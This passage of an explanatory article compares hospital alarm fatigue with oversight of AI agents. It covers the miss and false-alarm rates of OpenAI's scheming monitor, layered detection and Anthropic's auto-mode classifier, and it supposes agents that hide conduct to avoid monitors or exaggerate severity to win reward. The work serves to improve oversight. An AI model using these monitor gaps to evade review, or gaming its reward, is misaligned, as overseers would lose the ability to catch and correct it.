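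- Bedside alarms are loud and interrupt other work. Comments on code wait silently until someone reads them, so the likelier problem is a growing backlog.
- A bedside monitor can misread a signal, but it doesn't write a plausible explanation of its mistake, as a critic model can.
- Patients don't try to avoid setting off the alarm. An AI agent might, in which case a monitor's silence would be less reassuring than its measured hit rate suggests.

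## Monitors and approval prompts for AI agents

A monitor for AI agents has to search far more activity than a bedside monitor, probably for even rarer events. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, of a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take one reader more than 30 years of full-time work. METR used AI agents for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000, and said these agents were often unreliable.

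METR at least knew that something had happened. A monitor has to pick out the bad sessions from all the others.

### Flags from 200,000 sessions a day

Suppose a company's agents complete 200,000 sessions a day, two of which involve serious misconduct. The company's monitor catches 90% of such sessions, and a person needs 15 minutes to check a flag, which is generous given how long the records can be. Bayes' rule then gives these results for different false-alarm rates:

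| False-alarm rate | Wrong flags a day | Right flags a day | Precision | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 1.8 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 1.8 | 0.9% | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 1.8 | 8% | 5.5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1.8 | 47% | 1 hour |

If the company has three reviewers who each work eight hours a day, they can check 96 flags a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, they would check fewer than half of the flags and find about 43% of the misconduct, even if they never made a mistake. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every three and a half days.

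A reviewer might well lose interest under these conditions, but stopping the checks would be a mistake. Finding one real case takes about 28 hours of work, and serious misconduct by an agent could easily do more harm than the loss of those hours. The company should hire more reviewers or improve the monitor.

### OpenAI's first figures

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from a monitor it runs on its own staff's coding agents. The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, read everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning. It covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and the more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes.

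SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the monitor. None set off an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor handled about 200,000 sessions a day and raised a moderate alert in one of every 30,000. That is roughly seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to check. Even if all 1,000 alerts had been wrong, the false-alarm rate at that severity would have been only about 1 in 30,000, so this monitor was not over-warning at the moderate level.

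The alert count doesn't reveal the precision or the hit rate. Two very different monitors could each have produced exactly 1,000 alerts from 30 million sessions:

- One monitor faces 900 sessions with real misconduct and flags 800 of them, along with 200 harmless sessions. Its hit rate is 89% and its precision is 80%.
- The other faces 5,000 sessions with real misconduct and flags 50 of them, along with 950 harmless ones. Its hit rate is 1% and its precision is 5%.

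To tell which of these is closer to true, OpenAI would need to know how many alerts its reviewers confirmed and how many bad sessions the monitor missed. The deliberate tests make the alert count harder to interpret because a flag on a planted case is always correct. Including those flags raises the measured precision without showing how often the monitor is right about ordinary work. The tests could show what share of planted misconduct the monitor catches, but only if OpenAI also counted the tests it missed.

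OpenAI's one piece of evidence about misses was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, and had found further incidents that they had not reported. This is reassuring about misconduct that employees notice, but such misconduct is likely to be obvious, and so should also be the easiest for a monitor to find. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of reports. If there were 30 and the monitor caught them all, it could still be missing up to about 10% of similar cases.

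If the monitor catches 90% of serious scheming, then no top-level alerts in 30 million sessions means that such scheming very probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 9 million sessions. If the monitor catches only 1%, the limit is 1 in 100,000, which would allow about 300 cases in the five months. A monitor that never gave top-level alerts would have produced the same record. OpenAI can therefore rely on the absence of alerts only as far as it has evidence for the monitor's hit rate.

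OpenAI also offers a similar monitor to outside developers, but says it does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of the interfaces that connect developers' programs to its models. A lack of alerts may therefore mean only that a developer is using an interface the monitor doesn't check.

### Four layers before a person

In October 2026 OpenAI set out a system with more steps between the agent and the reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response:

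- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it generates each token. They pass concerning signals on for closer investigation.
- Layer 1 is a reviewer based on a language model.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent. An agent can use tools to look for more evidence, while a simple reviewer judges only what it receives.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

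Developers usually layer monitors this way to save money. A probe adds little to the cost of running the model, so a developer can run it on everything and save the expensive checks for the small share of sessions that look suspicious. Layers also reduce the number of false flags that reach people. The next table uses invented rates to show how far four layers could narrow down the 200,000 daily sessions in the earlier example. "Passes on" is given as a share of the sessions each layer receives.

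| Layer | Passes on, of bad sessions | Passes on, of harmless sessions | Bad sessions left | Harmless sessions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 2 | 200,000 |
| Probes | 99% | 5% | 1.98 | 10,000 |
| Reviewing model | 95% | 5% | 1.88 | 500 |
| Investigating agent | 95% | 5% | 1.79 | 25 |
| Automated investigation | 95% | 20% | 1.70 | 5 |

People would then receive about seven flags a day, and one in four would be right. If the probes reported directly to people, they would send 10,000 flags a day, and about one in 5,000 would be right.

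The drawback is that a later layer can wrongly drop a session that contains misconduct but can't recover one that an earlier layer dropped, so the whole system in this example misses 15% of the misconduct even though the probes miss only 1%. The false alarms may also be harder to remove than the table suggests. The harmless sessions that reach the later layers are the odd-looking ones, such as an agent handling passwords at its user's request, and the same features that triggered a probe may also cause a reviewing model to flag them.

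OpenAI lists three ways of checking this system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat it. The tests can measure the monitors' hit rate, but only for misconduct that somebody has already seen or imagined. Finding what the monitors miss in ordinary use requires reading sessions that raised no alarm.

The simplest audit is to read a random sample of unflagged sessions, but this works poorly when misconduct is rare. If auditors read 3,000 sessions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 contains misconduct. With 200,000 sessions a day, there could still be about 200 bad ones, a hundred times as many as the example assumes. A random sample would reveal a common kind of misbehaviour that every layer missed, but it would almost certainly not find the 0.3 bad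 sessions a day that the layers in the example miss.

Auditors could find bad sessions more efficiently by searching those that a later layer dismissed. In the example, about 1 in 5,000 of the sessions that the investigating agent dismisses is bad, compared with 1 in 660,000 of all unflagged sessions. But auditors would learn nothing this way about the sessions that the probes never passed on.

### Testing the people who review the flags

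Reviewers read the flagged record, judge whether the conduct is really concerning, and decide how to respond. They can make mistakes at each step, so the system's hit rate depends partly on their performance.

Developers often test only the automated part of monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic both construct records of harmful things a misaligned agent might do, called synthetic attacks, and check whether a monitor flags them. In early 2026, Anthropic's published results included the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flagged. Later filters could discard flagged records, but the results did not include the share that reached a human reviewer.

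If a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, later filters keep 85% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they receive as serious, the whole system catches 61%. Someone who saw only the monitor's figure would think it caught 90%. A developer could measure all three rates by sending synthetic attacks through the whole process and counting how many the reviewers escalate. It could also record how long each decision takes, because a correct decision two days after an agent has leaked a file may not help much. The results would apply to real misconduct only if the synthetic attacks resembled it.

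A reviewer who sees only the records that several filters have passed on has some reason to take each one seriously, but developers who approve an agent's actions one at a time usually have no such reason. Anthropic has measured how well these developers do.

### A warning before every action

In its original default mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. These approval prompts are warnings whose hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, at least for the kinds of action that require permission. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so the user can't tell whether an action is dangerous from the fact that a prompt appeared, and has to judge that from the command shown in the prompt.

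Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading, noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual actions.

Neither comparison proves much by itself. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user who objects only to danger will approve 99.9% of them. People can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and that happens much more often than a dangerous command. Like the rate at which doctors override drug alerts, an approval rate doesn't show how many decisions were mistakes.

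Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

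Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, most of which are presumably harmless. The two groups are different, but if testers rejected harmless commands about as often as ordinary users reject prompts, then late in a session they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

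Alarm fatigue may explain some of this failure, but testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so the prompts they had seen that day can't explain most of it. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts at work, or may not have understood the commands. They may also have cared little about what happened in a test environment that contained none of their own code, like the drivers who went around lowered gates in a simulator. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

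The later decline could also have several causes. Testers may have grown tired of the prompts, but they may also have taken them less seriously because, after fifty harmless ones, it was reasonable to expect the next to be harmless. If testers who approve quickly also get through more prompts, the long sessions would contain more careless people. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

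If a user takes ten seconds to read each approval prompt and one prompt in 5,000 is for a dangerous command, the user spends about 14 hours reading for every dangerous command. That is too much time if the damage would take an afternoon to repair, but very little if the command would delete a company's production database.

Many users have turned the prompts off, at least in part. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. A nurse in the Philadelphia hospital needed a physician's order to change an alarm limit, but a developer can turn off every prompt with one setting and will then miss the rare useful one.

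### The classifier that replaced most prompts

In auto mode, a classifier model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Actions that only read files, and edits to files within the project, don't need its approval. For the rest, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, a second stage reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning.

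Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the results for the real actions.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
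| Real overreaching actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| d′ | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The second stage discards about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct objections to real overreaching actions. The invented four-layer example has the same tradeoff, but the rates here are measured. The second stage is better than the first at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, and it also makes the system less likely to block actions.

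The false-alarm rate comes from a large sample, but the miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not clearly given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

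Results on other test sets vary widely. The classifier missed 11% of the commands in the experiment with human testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks against it, of which it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which 81% of the risky actions went through. The test's 128 requests were deliberately ambiguous, so that figure does not describe ordinary use, but Anthropic also found that the classifier was weak when it was unclear what the user had agreed to. None of these numbers is the classifier's general hit rate, because the rate depends on which dangers the test includes.

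If every block went to a person, auto mode could cause alarm fatigue of its own. Only 17% of blocks would be correct if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, and only 2% if one in 10,000 were. But a block normally goes to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. The user has to step in only if the agent can't find one, for instance after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads the agent to try again without anyone having to review it.

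The number of blocks is poor evidence that the classifier is useful. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with about 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure.

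Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The model found serious harm of this kind in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, auto mode could have a lower share without being safer if the safety systems flag it more readily for trivial reasons. Users also chose their own mode, and may have based that choice on how risky the work was.

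The experiment with testers allows a cleaner comparison because the people and the classifier judged the same commands. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those. Adding the testers as a second check on the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it changes important production systems. These reviewers might do better than the testers did, because they know the system and have something to lose. They might also pay more attention to a few prompts that the classifier passes to them than to a prompt before every command, but the experiment did not test that.

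## Ways to keep warnings informative, and what they cost

Hospitals have already tried to reduce warnings by changing the default limits on their monitors or training nurses to set the limits for each patient. This mostly raises the threshold for a warning, which removes false warnings and many trivial ones. But it also removes some useful warnings, and the ones that remain can differ as little in urgency as before.

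### Changing the defaults and training the nurses

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot in a 20-bed American intensive care unit. The hospital changed 17 settings on its heart monitors and retrained the nurses. It switched off ten kinds of alarm, at least one of which duplicated another. Over ten weeks, alarms fell by a third, from 88 to 59 per patient per day.

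Nearly all of that drop, about 26 of the 29 alarms, came from the types of alarm the hospital had switched off. Oxygen alarms did not fall, although the monitors now averaged each reading over ten seconds. Arterial blood pressure alarms fell only from 38 to 34 a day and made up more than half of the remaining alarms. Each patient's monitor still gave an alarm about every 24 minutes.

The nurses' opinions changed little. Of the 24 who answered the survey before and after the pilot, no more than six changed their view on any of its 22 statements, and half still wanted more training on the monitors. The pilot did not end the alarm fatigue the nurses described. They may have answered the remaining alarms faster, but nobody timed their responses.

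Training had a more hopeful result in an Iranian intensive care unit. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues gave 60 nurses six workshops on alarms and observed the unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after (*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, 2021).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including technical ones | 142 | 267 |
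| Alarms that a nurse answered | 299 (43%) | 324 (62%) |
| Responses that the researchers judged effective | 270 (39%) | 245 (47%) |

The percentages rose mainly because the total number of alarms fell. Nurses answered only 25 more alarms, and the number of effective responses fell. The near doubling of true alarms is also odd. Better settings could have caused some of it, but the unit may have had sicker patients in the second period, and there was no comparison unit to rule that out.

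A hospital in Baltimore raised the threshold for its drug alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that the share of orders with an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, while acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. Among orders with a single alert, prescribers accepted fewer interaction alerts after the change, down from 398 of 19,217 in the five months before it to 175 of 4,461 in the five months after.

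The acceptance rate for those alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but prescribers may not have changed their behaviour. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would produce the same rise. Less fatigue should also have raised acceptance of other alerts, but it stayed at 7.7% for duplicate drugs and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergies. The change also removed about 220 alerts that might have changed a prescription, and nobody checked how many of them mattered.

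Long-term effects are uncertain too. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found varied benefits and little direct evidence about patient safety or lasting improvement. In one German programme, the modest reduction in noise had partly worn off at follow-up.

These trials are a reason not to judge an AI critic's new threshold by the number of comments or the share that developers accept, because both figures can improve while developers fix fewer serious bugs. The critic's developer has to count the serious bugs that people fix before and after the change.

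### Grading warnings by severity

Grades treat flat warnings. They don't remove anything, so in principle they cost no hits.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two American hospitals whose prescribing software used the same service to find dangerous drug combinations. Only one hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity. Prescribers there complied with 29% of the alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital.

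For the most severe alerts, the acceptance rate was 100% at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on tiered alerts, attributes the 100% to the first hospital's use of hard stops, which prescribers could not override. Compliance with a hard stop doesn't show whether anyone read the alert, and a hard stop is dangerous if the alert can be wrong.

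The moderately severe alerts are a better test because prescribers could override them at both hospitals. They accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the one without. But the slide suggests a possible cause other than the labels, since the tiered system interrupted people less often. The hospitals may also have differed in many ways besides their software.

Bedside alarms show a similar pattern. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. For low-severity alarms, every five or so additional alarms an hour was associated with one more second of delay, while for high-severity alarms it took 128 additional alarms an hour. Part of the gap between the grades comes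 from the equipment, because a high-severity alarm keeps sounding until somebody goes to the bedside, while a low-severity one stops if the patient recovers.

### When everything is critical

Suppose a critic writes 100 comments, ten of which describe serious bugs, and a developer has time to read 20. If the critic labels 20 comments "critical", including nine of the ten about serious bugs, the developer can read those 20 and find nine serious bugs. If it labels 95 comments "critical", including all ten about serious bugs, the labels barely help, because the developer finds about two serious bugs, the same as by reading comments at random.

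Software that warns prescribers about drug interactions can over-warn. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that one teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe". Prescribers overrode 88% of them, and half of all the alerts concerned a single pairing of two kinds of blood thinner. At another hospital, an expert panel reviewed the 201 most frequent interaction alerts and lowered the severity of 99 (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015, *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*).

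Severity inflation is hard to prevent because whoever assigns the grade gets attention by exaggerating and isn't harmed when the label loses its meaning. An AI critic would also learn to exaggerate if its developer rewarded it whenever a programmer acted on a comment. Wu's AI reviewers already tended to exaggerate severity.

A developer could cap the share of comments that may carry the top grade. This forces the critic to pick out the most serious bugs, but if a program has many serious bugs, some will be graded too low. Another option is to have people grade a sample of the comments afterwards and penalise the critic when its grades differ from theirs. These people first need to agree on what the grades mean, which even pharmacists have not managed for drug interactions. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no clear consensus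 on the severity classes or their names.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

A warning can also include an estimate of how likely the problem is, which is different from how severe it would be. A critic might give a 20% chance to a bug that would delete a database and a 99% chance to a typo.

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms on people who tracked a target while an alarm helped them with a second task. According to Wickens and Colcombe, showing likelihood did not affect tracking, but it helped people do better on the second task when tracking was hard.

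*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, shows more clearly what people do with the extra information. The study compared three alarm systems, using 44 students and the simulated chemical plant from Manzey's earlier experiments. The systems were equally accurate (d′ = 1.7), and each flagged 68 of 100 containers. The ordinary system gave one kind of alarm, which was right 43% of the time. The second split the same flags into 16 red alarms (88% right) and 52 yellow warnings (29% right). The third gave 16 red alarms, 18 amber warnings (50% right) and 34 yellow ones (18% right).

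Participants could not check the containers, so within each colour they could only guess. The last three rows of the table give rough estimates, based on that guessing, of what their responses achieved.

| | One kind of alarm | Red and yellow | Red, amber and yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags answered | 38 of 68 | 28 of 68 | 29 of 68 |
| Faulty containers repaired | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Sound containers repaired | 22 | 10 | 9 |
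| Flagged faults ignored | 13 | 12 | 9 |

With colour-coded alarms, participants answered every red alarm and made far fewer needless repairs. The number of misses did not differ significantly between the systems. Participants with the three-colour system answered only one of the 34 yellow warnings, although about six of the 34 were right. This was sensible because the scoring penalised a missed fault and a needless repair equally. If a miss were much worse than a needless repair, ignoring yellow warnings could do harm.

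In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, adding a third alert level did not help pilots. In one experiment, they tracked somewhat worse with the three-level alert than with the two-level one. The middle level covered aircraft that would pass at the edge of the danger zone, and it was correct about half the time, so pilots may have learned little from it except that they had to look for themselves.

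### Requiring evidence

A developer can require a critic to support each problem it raises with evidence, such as an input on which the program fails. This helps with false warnings like the mistaken claims of faulty logic that were common in Jin and Chen's tests. Running the program on the input would immediately settle many of these claims.

Evidence also makes the remaining warnings quicker to check. In the earlier example, a ten-minute check was worthwhile when more than 2% of warnings were right. If evidence shortens the check to one minute, that threshold falls to 0.2%.

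Unlike raising the threshold, requiring the critic to demonstrate each fault can improve discriminability, because attempting a demonstration helps separate real faults from imagined ones. Take Critic A from the earlier examples, which flags 90 of 100 faulty outputs and 90 of 900 sound ones. Suppose it can demonstrate 70 of the real faults and produces a convincing but mistaken demonstration for nine of the false ones. Precision rises from 50% to 89% and d′ from 2.56 to about 2.85, but the overseer is no longer warned of 20 real faults that the critic previously flagged.

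Those 20 probably won't be a random selection, because a crash is easier to demonstrate than a missing requirement or a design that will cause trouble in a year. A critic could put suspected faults it can't demonstrate in a separate list below the demonstrated ones, so that an overseer with spare time can still look at them. Critics can also invent evidence. When no program can test that evidence, a second model has to check it, as in DeepSeek's meta-verification.

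### Ranking under a fixed budget

An overseer with time to check 100 of 1,000 outputs needs a critic to identify the 100 most suspicious ones, not to decide which deserve a warning. If the overseer checks 100 of Critic A's 180 flags at random, they find 50 faults. With Critic B, which is equally able but flags 412 outputs, they find about 24. If either critic ranks the outputs by suspicion, the first 100 contain about 74 faults. The warning threshold then no longer matters, because the overseer's time determines how many outputs they check.

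Ranking warnings by how strongly the critic suspects a problem pushes false warnings to the bottom. Ranking them by that suspicion multiplied by severity pushes nitpicks down too, and it stops the critic from presenting everything as equally important, because only one comment can be ranked first.

The budget should be a maximum and not a target, or the critic will use all of it however good the work is, as Wu's simulated reviewers did. If each program has its own limit of three comments, the critic will leave out real bugs in a terrible program and have comments left over for a good one. Sharing one budget across all the programs avoids this. A shared budget can still leave out real faults on a day when they are unusually common, so the overseer should be able to see how many suspicious items were omitted.

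### Making honest confidence pay

An overseer can use a ranking to tell which warnings are more likely to be right, but needs a probability to judge whether any of them is worth checking. That probability should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims made with 70% confidence turn out to be right.

A critic will state honest probabilities if its reward is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the true belief earns the most on average. The best-known one is based on the Brier score. If the critic states a probability q that an output has a serious fault, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, then:

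reward = 1 − (q − y)²

Suppose the critic really believes there is a 30% chance of a fault.

| Stated confidence | Reward if there is a fault | Reward if there is none | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

If a critic believes the probability is p and states q, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Overstating the probability lowers the average reward as much as understating it by the same amount.

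Similar formulas can fail to reward a critic for stating its true belief. DeepSeek rewarded its proof verifier with 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the expert's. That may be fine for grades, but if a developer used it for probabilities, the critic would learn to sound certain. It would get the highest expected reward by stating 0% when it believed 30%, and 100% when it believed 70%.

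The rule also works only if the critic can't choose what it is scored on. If the Brier formula rewarded each comment separately, the critic could write hundreds of comments about obvious typos, state 100% each time, and get full marks for all of them. The developer should score one fixed question about every output, such as whether it has a serious fault, including outputs the critic would otherwise not comment on.

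When one output in ten is faulty, a critic that states 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, and its average reward is still 0.91. Critic A, stating 50% for the outputs it flags and 1.2% for the rest, would average about 0.945. As faults get rarer, this gap in reward shrinks until it is hardly detectable in training. Developers would then want to train on a set with more faults, but that would upset the critic's calibration. A critic that learned to state 90% when half the items were faulty should state 50% when only a tenth are.

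Anyone who relies on a model's stated confidence should therefore test it on the work at hand. An evaluator can collect 100 claims that the critic made with 80% confidence and count how many are right. If the critic is calibrated, the count should usually fall between 72 and 88. The evaluator should repeat the test after any change to the model or its settings, since even a change in temperature shifted the criterion in Cacioli's experiments.

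### Auditing the critic

The remedies described so far change what the critic reports to the overseer. An audit checks whether any of them worked, and it needs three kinds of items because each reveals a different error.

Clean controls, which are samples of work known to be good, reveal a critic's false warnings. If experts also grade the critic's remarks on these samples, the grades show how many nitpicks it makes about good work and how severe it rates them.

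An auditor can measure a critic's hit rate by planting faults. If the critic catches all 29 planted faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of faults like those. Planted faults can also help keep reviewers alert, which is hard when they check 32 flags a day and see a real case only twice a week. If one flag in 20 is a plant, they see one or two plants a day, which takes 5% of their time. The company has to keep the plants out of its ordinary statistics, and reviewers may learn to recognise plants instead of faults.

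Random checks of unflagged items can find faults that nobody thought to plant. Suppose that 1% of the unflagged items are faulty. An auditor who reads 299 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If the auditor recognises only 80% of the faults they read, they need to read 373 items. Measuring the fault rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 checks.

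About 1.2% of the outputs that Critic A passes are faulty, but these make up 10% of all the faults, so the fault rate among unflagged outputs is different from the share of faults the critic misses. Serious misconduct by AI agents is far rarer, so random checks mostly find nothing and auditors have to depend on planted cases.

Auditors can also review the warnings that people dismissed. At the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode most "very severe" alerts, pharmacists reviewed overrides and made a recommendation in 3.2% of cases. Prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations, so pharmacists reviewed about 40 overrides for each recommendation that a prescriber accepted. That is a fair amount of work, but it gives the hospital an estimate of how often its prescribers ignore something important.

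### When one miss could be catastrophic

Most of these remedies cause reviewers to miss some real faults, and there is a serious argument for refusing to miss any. If missing a fault does as much harm as 10,000 wasted checks, then anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that fault is worth checking. A reviewer's irritation matters very little compared with a stolen model or a destroyed power grid. On this view, a critic whose warnings are nearly always false is doing its job, and a reviewer who stops listening is at fault.

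Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots did better when their alert erred toward false alarms, and concluded that this bias can be justified. But 70% of those alerts were correct, and the researchers advised caution about applying the result to systems where far fewer are.

The argument assumes that somebody checks every flag. With time for only 200 checks, the overseer found 90 faults with Critic A but about 48 with Critic B, so extra warnings can cause misses. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages*, found the same thing with real people. Of the four alarm systems they compared, people using a simple alarm with a strict threshold missed the fewest faults, even though that alarm itself missed more faults than the others.

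A second automatic stage can sometimes make a low threshold workable. Suppose another model examines B's 412 flags, keeps 95% of the right ones and discards 80% of the wrong ones. About 156 flags reach the overseer, who can check them all and finds 94 faults, more than with A. Layered monitoring is based on this idea, and hospitals are working on it too. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* reviewed 69 publications, mostly about software that filters out technically false alarms. It called for more work on alarms that are true but need no action, which are harder to filter.

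The second stage is a poor answer in several situations:

- The overseer has enough time. With more than about 390 checks available, they would find more faults by reading B's flags unfiltered, because the filter throws away 5% of the real ones. If a miss is truly catastrophic, it may be cheaper to hire more reviewers than to accept that loss.
- Both stages make the same mistakes. If the second model clears only 20% of the wrong flags, 344 reach the overseer, who finds about 54 faults in 200 checks. That is hardly better than no filter.
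- The harm happens before the second stage finishes. The system then has to hold the action while it decides, and every false alarm delays legitimate work.
- The worst cases are the ones that the filter is most likely to clear. An agent that is trying to hide what it does may leave a record that looks odd at first and innocent on closer reading.

The last situation is the most worrying because it doesn't show up in an average hit rate. An overseer who checks 200 of B's 412 flags at random has a 49% chance of reaching any particular one. A filter that keeps 95% of ordinary faults but fewer than half of the catastrophic ones would therefore do worse on catastrophic faults than checking flags at random.
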